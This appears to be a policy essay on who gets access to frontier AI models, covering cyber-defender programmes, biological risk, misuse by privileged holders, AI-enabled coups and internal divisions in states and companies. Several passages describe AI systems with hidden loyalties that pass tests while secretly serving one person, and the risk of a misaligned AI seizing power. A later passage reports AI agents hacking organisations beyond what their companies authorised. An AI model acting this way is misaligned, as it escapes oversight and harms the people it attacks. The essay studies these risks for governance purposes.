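Developers have had trouble keeping out people who would misuse a model without also keeping out defenders who need it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so the roughly 200 members of its access programme in June were at most about 0.1% of them. That share understates the programme's reach, because one patch from Microsoft or the Linux Foundation can protect millions of users. However, a software patch does not fix a hospital's badly configured network.

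Excluded defenders can also be left with models that refuse to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders met high refusal rates across frontier models in the summer. Hugging Face was one of them. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* said that the people responding could not use frontier models when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July. He thought Daybreak Blue had fixed this problem.

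But easier admission makes it harder to keep attackers out. Max Justicz, an entrepreneur who looks for security flaws as a hobby, told TechCrunch that he had joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reports that Justicz then took two hours to find a severe flaw in software used on Linux servers, which the maintainers patched. Justicz also said that OpenAI seemed to have since made Daybreak Blue less useful for finding flaws. That would be a sensible response to light vetting, though it would also limit what honest members can do.

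The companies' commercial interests do not always favour caution. OpenAI sees sales of defensive cyber security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, so it has a reason to admit paying customers. Security firms inside the programmes also gain an advantage over competitors outside them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says the company is putting its models into other firms' security products to reach defenders who cannot get or afford direct access. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services.

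### The case for wider access

People who think developers restrict their models too much can cite Justicz as a good example. He found a dangerous flaw that others had missed, but no company would have put him on a list of 50 critical organisations. Attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, so restrictions on the best closed models may hinder only people who follow the rules.

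Wider access also lets more outsiders test the models, including critics whom a developer might exclude and evaluators such as AISI, which did not get Claude Mythos 5.1. Toh and Jain add that open weights allow independent audits, let people run models privately and reduce dependence on a few companies. That last benefit became more valuable after the June order cut off America's allies.

Security researchers had a similar argument over software flaws long before it arose over AI models. Some wanted to publish every flaw immediately to force companies to repair it, while companies and official response teams preferred to warn the maintainer privately first. Governments also tried to restrict hacking tools, and in 2013 they added intrusion software to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement. Happe and colleagues recount how this hindered routine work, such as sharing details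 of flaws across borders, until researchers and companies objected and governments narrowed the rules. Badly drawn limits on AI models could do similar harm.

Opponents of wide access reply that it also equips attackers, who can act faster. An attacker needs only one open flaw, while a defender has to fix them all and then wait for users to install the patches. Happe and colleagues expect AI hacking tools to favour attackers in the short term, even if they eventually make good security cheaper for everyone. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, similarly warned that attackers using AI were "likely to overwhelm" defenders before they could patch.

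Which side is right depends partly on how quickly defenders can repair flaws. In the invented example with 100 repairs a month, releasing the model to everyone at once would be as safe as a six-month head start only if the release made repairs 20 times as fast. With 20 repairs a month, repairs would need to be only 30% faster, because the work would take about four years and a six-month head start covers little of it. The size of the open-source backlog suggests that volunteer-run software is closer to the slow case.

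Wider access would probably speed up repair at companies that can patch their own code, as the 2,100 patches made with a public model suggest. It would do less for volunteers who already receive more reports than they can handle, because additional users would mostly send them more. These volunteers need help checking and writing patches. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source developers may help, but it consists of Claude usage credits, which do not pay for a maintainer's time. OpenAI's Linux search, which cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per potential issue, was more useful to them because OpenAI also prepared patches.

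Developers can offer tiered access as a middle option between a short list and full release. Toh and Jain propose three tiers, with open weights for modest educational models, registration for more capable ones and recorded access for vetted organisations at the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI now do something similar for cyber security. The main difference is that Toh and Jain want public bodies to decide who belongs in each tier, whereas the companies mostly decide for themselves, reportedly with growing influence from the White House. Public criteria would give defenders who are refused access a way to challenge the decision.

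### Why biological weapons are different

Defenders against biological weapons mostly lack an equivalent of the software patch, which a company can send to millions of computers within days. If a model showed how to make a dangerous pathogen, defenders could use their head start to work on vaccines, treatments or better detection, but they would have to guess which of many possible threats to prepare for, then develop, test, manufacture and distribute the countermeasures. A few months of early access would therefore postpone the danger more than reduce it, much like keeping the model secret from everybody in the invented example.

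Biology has another barrier, because making a weapon takes more than instructions. Happe and colleagues note that setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, which limits abuse, while running an AI hacking tool costs very little. A leaked model would therefore immediately equip many more people for cyber attacks than for biological ones, though a successful biological attack could do damage that no later fix would reverse.

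Developers therefore have good reason to treat cyber and biological abilities separately, even within one model. They can release cyber abilities in stages as defenders make repairs, but should limit the most dangerous biological help to researchers with a specific need for it, with no planned date for general release. Toh and Jain's proposal allows for this by putting a system specialised in biological design in a stricter tier than a general system of equal ability. But one developer's restrictions cannot stop another from releasing a capable open-weight model. A lag of six or seven months before such a release gives software companies time to repair many of the flaws in their products, while a vaccine programme might barely have begun.

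## Misuse by those who hold privileged access

Restricting a dangerous model does not stop the people who still have access from misusing it.

### How fewer holders change the risk

When a government or developer limits a capability to a few holders, several things change at once:

- Fewer people are in a position to misuse it.
- Each remaining holder can do more harm, because its targets cannot defend themselves with an equal tool.
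- Fewer outsiders understand the capability well enough to recognise abuse.
- Holders have more reason to try something they expect to get away with.

An invented example shows how these effects can pull against each other. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of trying to misuse its model, and each of the other holders has an independent chance d of stopping the attempt. With n holders, the expected number of successful attempts per century is:

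n(1 − d)^(n − 1)

| Number of holders | Successes per century if nobody can stop an attempt (d = 0) | Successes per century if each other holder has an even chance of stopping it (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.02 |

The middle column fits an attack such as the release of a pathogen, which other holders could hardly undo. Every extra holder increases that danger. The right-hand column may better fit an attempt to seize power, which takes longer and has to overcome opponents. A second holder makes no difference there, because it doubles the number of possible culprits but halves each one's chance of success. Adding a holder to a group of n lowers the risk only if d exceeds 1/(n + 1).

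Policy has to deal with both dangers. In the example, going from one holder to five adds four unstoppable attacks per century and prevents about 0.7 seizures of power. That reduces total harm only if a seizure of power is at least about six times as bad as an attack.

The extra holders also have to be independent of each other. Suppose that in half of all attempts none of the other holders would resist, perhaps because the same government controls them all. Five holders would then produce about 2.7 seizures of power per century, more than a single holder would.

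The 1% isn't fixed either. A sole holder is more likely to succeed and therefore more tempted to try, so the example understates the risk from a sole holder. But a government that admits only a few holders can vet them carefully, and they may be more trustworthy than the next hundred applicants.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Coups usually need many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection.

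If AI systems did much of the work of the armed forces and the civil service, whoever controlled those systems could have an unlawful order carried out without persuading thousands of people to obey it. Even a partly automated army could be dangerous, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out of it.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, behaving normally in tests and everyday work while secretly serving one person, such as the head of the company that built it. Once AI systems do most AI research, a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the systems it helps build. A government might then equip its forces with thousands of these systems before anyone noticed the loyalty.

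Exclusive access makes misuse harder to counter. A small group with AI that surpassed human experts in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design could use it to plan a seizure of power. If other groups had similar systems, they could use them to search for hidden loyalties, trace cyber attacks and organise resistance.

The argument describes how a coup could work, but it is not evidence that one is likely. Armed forces in 2026 still depend on people, and most of the argument concerns systems that do not exist yet. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* also pointed out that would-be rulers would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would expose everyone to the risk of an AI takeover as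 well as a human one.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for developers and governments:

- Developers write rules that forbid their models from helping with a coup, whoever asks, and put similar terms in government contracts.
- Several independent teams test whether models follow the rules, and search the models, their training data and the training code for hidden loyalties.
- Security measures stop everyone, including senior executives, from secretly retraining a model or using a version without guardrails.
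- Developers disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and they give several independent groups access to the models.
- Governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.
- Legislatures and government departments hire people with the technical skill to oversee frontier developers.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that one person cannot remove all of them, and that leaders may consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity. Leaders also have a reason to agree to safeguards early, while none of them knows who will end up with the best AI.

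Some of the safeguards conflict with efforts to prevent misuse by outsiders. Giving several groups access makes a secret seizure of power more difficult, but it also creates more places from which a model could leak. Independent testers may need a version without guardrails, which is the version a plotter would most want.

### Why one project would concentrate power

Hadshar and Davidson also wrote Forethought's note on a single Western project, so the two works are not independent support for each other.

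A merged project would have more computing power, staff and money than any of the separate companies. It would also have no Western competitors with the expertise and the incentive to expose its wrongdoing. It would probably be closer to the government too, because, as Forethought points out, a president can become much more involved in one project than in five. The project would then get more of the state's resources, while the state would be less able to judge it from outside.

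The rest of the world would also lose power, because a sole project could keep its best model for itself, whereas competing companies want to sell theirs soon and cheaply. Today that would mean worse software for everyone else. If AI came to do most skilled work, lacking access to the best model could leave them with much less money and influence.

Supporters of a single project can reply that good design would prevent much of this. Private companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. In one version Forethought describes, the project would do only pretraining and safety testing, and would have to share near-frontier models with several companies. The law could bar the project from making money, buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. A legislature could control its budget and demand reports, and courts could block unlawful orders.

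Forethought thinks these limits would help but would be easier to reverse than competition, because a sole project would follow them as a matter of policy and wouldn't need them to survive. If one of three developers stops selling its best model, customers go to the other two and it loses money, without anyone enforcing a rule. A sole project could stop selling its best model without losing anything it needed. Removing a rule inside one project might take only an instruction to its director, whereas ending competition would require taking over several organisations, whose owners, staff and lawyers would notice and object.

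The June suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows both how fast a government can withdraw access and why a second supplier matters.

Competition can also disappear, particularly if one company automates AI research and leaves the others behind. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models near the frontier, or to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. A government could repeal these rules too, but as long as the rivals existed, they would defend the rules because they depended on them.

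Competition does less to prevent misuse by a government that buys from the companies. In the spring, while the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, it agreed with seven other AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. A government with several suppliers can replace one that refuses to do something, so having many companies is not enough to prevent misuse. This does not favour centralisation, because a single project inside the government might find it even harder to refuse.

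Forethought says its guess that centralisation is a bad idea could be wrong, for example if governments can protect only one project from theft, or if regulation fails to restrain several projects. Hadshar and Davidson also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

### What the US government can already use

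The US government already has access that ordinary customers lack, partly through CAISI's agreements to test models from five developers before release. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. Evaluators from across the government can take part, the tests can run in classified environments, and developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

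Testers need versions of a model without safeguards to learn what it could do if someone defeated those safeguards. But access to these versions remains a privilege after the public release, because anyone who has one can get help that the safeguards block for the public.

The voluntary 30-day review that President Trump ordered in June is a separate route to privileged access. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can also work with the government to choose which trusted partners get a reviewed model next.

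Thirty days is a short lead, because the frontier rises by little more than one index point in that time at the rate Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that officials also encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release. The government would gain more from early access if AI progress accelerated, or if it kept the versions without safeguards after the tests and used them for other work.

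Agencies also use frontier models in their own operations. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that Tim Kosiba, the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said in August that his agency wanted "access to all the models". Citing the New York Times, the article adds that the NSA was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, using it to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

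Whether hacking a rival state counts as misuse is partly a political judgement. But the NSA both protects networks and breaks into them, so it can be tempted to keep a security flaw secret and exploit it rather than have it fixed.

### What limits the government's use

The White House order calls for requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. It also says that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. A developer therefore could not sue an agency under the order for breaking those requirements, though it might be able to sue under a separate contract or another law.

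The framework for implementing the order contains more specific protections, according to people who described it to Axios. It would limit which employees could use a model, keep the model in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of access. Several officials would share the review, so no single office would control it. These are sensible precautions against thieves and rogue employees, but they would do less to stop an unlawful instruction from the top of the government, because the people giving the instruction and those keeping the logs could all work for the president.

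Kosiba said that people would always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law. Such review preserves some of the human cooperation that Davidson and colleagues fear losing. But the check weakens as the volume of AI work grows, because a person approving thousands of actions a day cannot look closely at each one.

Organizations have sometimes gained privileged access before there were clear rules for using it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, got full access to Mythos Preview in June. About a week later, the White House had still not set clear rules for its use, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

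A developer loses much of its control over a model if an agency runs a copy on a classified network instead of using the developer's service. Defense One notes that "access" could mean either arrangement, and Kosiba did not say which models the NSA used or whether it had any unreleased ones.

Secrecy around the review framework also makes it harder for outsiders to notice abuse. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, not the framework itself. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies at an early-August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, and that the final version had no process for reporting incidents to the public. A critic quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) complained that a developer cannot see or contest the test that decides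 whether its model is "covered".

CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become less open too. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. This could give the center more influence and money, as some people quoted in the article hope, but it could also make it harder for staff to publish a finding that embarrasses the president or a favoured company.

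The center's halt in publishing has been partial, since its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI is public. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for AI incidents that the center helped write in October. They cover AI agents that break an operator's rules without instruction, which is a different problem from an official who tells an agent to break the law.

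So far, Congress has been a weak check. In June, after reports that the center had been told to stop publishing, Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let it continue where possible (Budd (2026), *CAISI Letter*). Congress asked more questions in August, but by November the center had still not resumed publishing. Courts have done more. A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. But Anthropic knew what the Pentagon had done and could afford to sue, while someone harmed by a secret use of AI may never learn that they have grounds to sue.

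### When fewer hands are safer

Misuse by outsiders is usually easier to notice than misuse by those with privileged access. If outsiders use a model to attack a hospital, staff notice when the computers stop working, and a developer that finds the account responsible can close it. Privileged holders who misuse a model may control the records that would reveal it. In 2013, the NSA's inspector general reported 12 confirmed cases to Senator Charles Grassley in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems since 2003, mostly to spy on partners or acquaintances. The cases were small, but some came to light only because the culprits confessed, so the true number could be higher.

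These kinds of misuse also differ in how easily people can recover from them. Companies can repair software and restore files after most cyber attacks, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. People who successfully seized power would control the courts, police and elections that might otherwise have removed them.

Whether fewer hands are safer depends on several facts, and the most important ones are unknown.

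| Deciding fact | Fewer hands are safer if | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Whether others with a similar model could stop the misuse | They could not | Defenders can repair some software in time, but nobody knows how well AI would help people resist a coup |
| Whether the holders are independent | They all answer to the same people | American companies have different owners but the same government |
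| How far ahead the holder is | Its lead is short | Open-weight models trail by six to seven months on cyber tasks, but unreleased models may be further ahead |
| Whether models refuse unlawful orders from their holder | They refuse reliably | Unknown for future systems, and developers already supply versions with safeguards removed |
| Whether auditors can find hidden loyalties | They can | Unknown for the systems that would matter most |
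| How often vetted holders abuse their access | Much less often than outsiders would | Unknown, partly because holders can keep abuse secret |

Restricting the best hacking models to vetted users is easier to justify than a permanent monopoly would be, at least while leads in AI are as short as they are in 2026. A developer or state that is six months ahead can do serious damage, but it probably cannot replace an army or stop others from catching up. This could change quickly if AI began to automate most of its own development.

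The case for a secure leader depends on a lead long enough to let the leader slow down, but such a lead also leaves everyone else less able to resist the leader. A two-year lead that allowed an extra year of safety work, for example, might reduce the risk of an accident while increasing the risk of a coup. Sharing slightly older models with several independent groups would ease this conflict if those models were good enough to expose what the newest one was doing, but nobody has yet shown how old they could be and still do this.

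## Whether states and AI companies act as single actors

A state or company that holds a privileged position is made up of people who disagree, compete with each other and sometimes disobey. The formal models of racing instead treat each state and company as a single actor with one set of aims. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a single level of enmity, and Gan has each lab choose a single research share. People who argue about policy often do the same when they ask what "the US" or "China" would do with a lead.

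### Three ways to explain a government's decision

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), by the political scientist Graham Allison, explains the events of October 1962 in three ways. The rational-actor model treats a government as a single decision-maker that weighs costs and benefits. The other two models are the best-known alternatives to that view. In the organisational-process model, a government is a collection of large organisations that follow their own procedures, and leaders mostly choose among things those organisations already know how to do. In the bureaucratic-politics model, officials with different jobs and interests bargain, and the result may be a policy that none of them wanted.

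The Soviet missile sites in Cuba show why the choice of model matters. The Soviets shipped the missiles in great secrecy but built the launch sites without camouflage and in the same layout as at home, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. A single actor that wanted secrecy would be unlikely to do this. Allison argues that different organisations handled the shipping and the building, and that the builders had never needed to hide a site inside the Soviet Union.

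The models also make different predictions about a privileged position.

| Model | What decides policy | What a government would do with exclusive access to an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | Costs and benefits to the country | Use it wherever it helps the country most |
| Organisational process | Procedures that agencies already have | Use it for existing tasks, in the agencies that have the clearances and computers to run it |
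| Bureaucratic politics | Bargaining between officials | Use it partly to strengthen whoever won control of it |

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) applies a similar idea to agreements between governments. Negotiators bargain with each other, but each must also satisfy groups at home that could block the deal, such as a parliament, a ministry or an industry. Putnam calls the set of deals these groups would accept a "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

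Suppose the US offers an ally early access to new models, and the ally promises in return not to fund its own frontier developer. The ally's parliament will accept this only if access starts at least 20 days before public release, and American agencies would allow up to 30 days, so any figure from 20 to 30 would work. Then one American agency insists on having each model to itself for the first 14 of the 30 days. The US can now offer at most 16 days, so no acceptable deal is left.

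If the negotiators had already signed a deal for 25 days, the US would break its promise even though the negotiators had meant to keep it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. The ally would struggle to tell it from cheating, and might start funding its own developer either way. The White House's September request to withhold new models from Britain's AISI created a similar problem.

A small win-set can also help negotiators. If the American negotiators convince the ally that US agencies would reject anything over 22 days, the ally may accept 20 or 21 instead of holding out for 25. Negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate the opposition they face at home.

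### One government, several policies towards Anthropic

The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of the single-actor assumption, because a federal court has examined much of the record. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and that autumn asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

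On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential to the country.

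Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the label, which he formally imposed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the label, emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here".

Hegseth had also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government's own lawyers later described a much narrower restriction in court. They said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon and, under a general licence, even to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary.

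By April, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. The district court cites news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use it, and that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the Pentagon was adopting an Anthropic model while other parts were removing the company's models.

The contradiction lasted into the autumn. The report of a plan to promote Anthropic abroad as a national champion came out on 15 November, and the company's shares began trading on 19 November. The next day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained that the administration needed to coordinate its messages better, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

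Michael argued that a company whose terms forbid weapons development is a risk to the Pentagon's suppliers, because they develop weapons. This is a serious concern for a military that depends on the software. But the restrictions he described were broader than the two that the district court said Anthropic had refused to give up.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had labelled it a risk under two separate laws, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

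| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August: the label is unlawful | 25 September: the label is lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to block military uses |

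The judges in both cases had to decide how much control Anthropic has over its models. The district court found that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the government had stopped claiming otherwise. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply changed versions later. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such manipulation.

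Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). This seems to describe Anthropic's conduct better, since a saboteur would not announce the restrictions in a contract. The majority was more willing to defer to the Pentagon's judgement on national security.

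The dispute is unresolved. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the government needs only one valid label to keep Claude out of military contracts.

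### Which model explains the dispute

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint written within days of the label, Grogan (2026) interprets the dispute as the government asserting its role as gatekeeper of a strategic technology. That reading treats the government as one actor and explains much of what happened. A government that wanted the best AI on its own terms might punish a supplier for setting limits, keep using the products it needed and promote the same supplier against Chinese competitors. The contradictory threats and the friendly email could have been hard bargaining.

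The organisational-process model more easily explains why a senior official would attack the company on television in the same week that his colleagues were reportedly preparing to help it win foreign customers. Michael's office wants weapons that no supplier can restrict, the NSA wants a model that is good at finding security flaws, and the Commerce Department wants exports. Each policy makes sense for the office responsible for it. The bureaucratic-politics model may also be right, but there is less evidence of bargaining because the public record contains little of what these officials said to each other.

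In 2026, decisions by the same government excluded Anthropic from military procurement and made it a potential holder of a privileged position in exports. A company in this position cannot tell which policy will last. This makes any award less effective at encouraging caution, because one department may punish a developer that behaves as another wants.

### How far Beijing directs Chinese developers

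The leaders of China's Communist Party set priorities, but ministries, local governments and competing companies have their own interests. Even so, outsiders often describe China as if it were carrying out a single plan.

Lieberthal and Oksenberg (1988), in *Policy Making in China*, studied large energy projects and found that ministries and provinces bargained over them, often for years. China's rules on generative AI changed through a similar process. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content, proposed requiring developers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final rules, which seven agencies issued in July, required developers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, attributes this softening partly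 to a debate among Chinese scholars, companies and officials.

Local governments fund developers to attract jobs and tax revenue. In March 2025, companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, according to Reuters. Local officials also encouraged a rush to build data centres. *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (Chen, 2025) cites Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. A single planner trying to win a race would have given the money to the companies that were short of good chips.

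Chinese AI companies also compete with each other. In May 2024, Alibaba cut the prices of some models by up to 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free. Qian notes that Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data, even though the government treats data as a national asset. Platforms such as WeChat keep their data closed to outsiders. Any one Chinese developer can therefore use only part of China's total computing power and data, unless the state forces the companies to pool them.

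The Chinese government can still overrule companies. In 2020, regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin. More recently, official guidance was enough to make large AI companies hold back from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, although they needed the computing power.

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors. DeepSeek reportedly could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers in its offices, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. The account relies on anonymous sources, but it fits a wider conflict of interest between the two companies. Keeping out American chips gives Huawei more customers and DeepSeek less computing power.

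The evidence suggests Beijing is better at stopping companies than at making them succeed. That would be useful in an agreement to slow down, which mostly requires companies to stop doing things. But local officials would have to help enforce it, and some of their cities have invested in the developers. Officials often give guidance in private, so nobody outside the system can say how closely the party directs frontier developers day to day.

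### What a company's promise covers

A company can be divided internally, although it may look more like a single actor than a state does because its chief executive can sign agreements for it. OpenAI's board had the legal power to decide who ran the company when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

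A company can also fail to keep a promise because its departments compete for the same resources. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling AI that is smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the research team never received anything close to that share. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month, said publicly that products had taken priority over safety, and joined Anthropic.

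When people like Leike leave, a company loses some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision. Departures can also create competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction. The racing models keep the number of competitors fixed during a race, so they don't account for a dispute inside the leading company adding another.

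Employees sometimes act together across company lines. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to Clearinghouse. They did so in their personal capacities, shortly after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In July, employees of several developers signed a joint letter. Such briefs and letters do not bind a company, but a developer that depends on scarce researchers has to consider what they might refuse to work on.

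A company can also own part of a competitor. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic while selling it computing power, as Grogan describes. Google would therefore share in Anthropic's profits if Anthropic won the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that reduces Google's enmity and lets Anthropic be slightly more careful when it is ahead.

A company's customers can also break its promises. The district court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. If Anthropic promised the public that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance, it would be relying on the Pentagon to comply.

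A newer problem is that AI agents can do things their company hasn't authorised. During cyber security tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations, which went beyond what the companies had authorised. The companies later paused some of their work, but only after their systems had done things that company leaders would have promised not to do.

The threat of dismissal or prison cannot deter an AI agent as it might an employee, and a company can run far more agents than it could hire people. Suppose an agent has a one in a million chance of exceeding its authority on each task. The chance of at least one incident is about 10% over 100,000 tasks, and an incident is almost certain over 10 million. The actual rate is unknown, and incidents may cluster because copies of a model share the same faults.

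### When the holder is a coalition

A promise of restraint is harder to keep when several bodies have to comply. Suppose a state agrees to slow down, and the agreement depends on ten bodies, such as developers, cloud companies and government agencies. If each has an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all ten do is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

For a 90% chance that all ten bodies comply, each would have to be about 99% reliable, assuming they fail independently. If each were 95% reliable and they always complied or failed together, perhaps because they all followed the same order, the chance would be 95%. It would be only 50% if no two ever failed at the same time.

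If one body within a state breaks an agreement, the harm depends on what the state promised. A single body can leak a model's weights or attack another country's data centre, so an agreement against either works only if every body complies. If the state agreed to develop AI more slowly, compliance by nine out of ten bodies may still achieve most of the benefit, unless the tenth is the leading developer.

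Competitors also have less reason to expect a firm to stop racing when several parties must agree to it. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, two firms can avoid a disastrous race if each sees at least a 5% chance that the other is willing to stop, and would know immediately if the other stopped. Suppose a firm can stop only if its chief executive, its board and its main government customer all agree, and each independently has a 40% chance of agreeing. The combined chance is 6.4%, just above the 5% threshold. If the shareholders must also agree, it falls to 2.6% and both firms keep racing.

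The people who made a promise may also lose power. If they have an 80% chance of staying in charge each year, they have about a 50% chance of lasting three years. An excluded party that must give up its own programme in exchange for lasting access has good reason to consider that risk.

Internal disagreement can prevent a leader from using its lead for safety, even when most of its members want to. Suppose the lead is seven months. A developer wants to stay two months ahead, the White House five and the Pentagon nine, so they would accept delays of five months, two months and none. If each can block a delay, the Pentagon will, even though the other two would both accept two months. Another reason Qian's contacts in Washington could not name a sufficient lead might be that no single person there decides how large a lead to keep.

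Divisions inside the excluded state also affect how safely the leader can proceed. Suppose the follower in Armstrong and colleagues' model trails by 0.4 and has a moderate faction with an enmity of 0.5 and a hostile faction with an enmity of 0.8. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 if the moderates are in charge but only 0.5 if the hostile faction is, and it must choose before it knows which will be.

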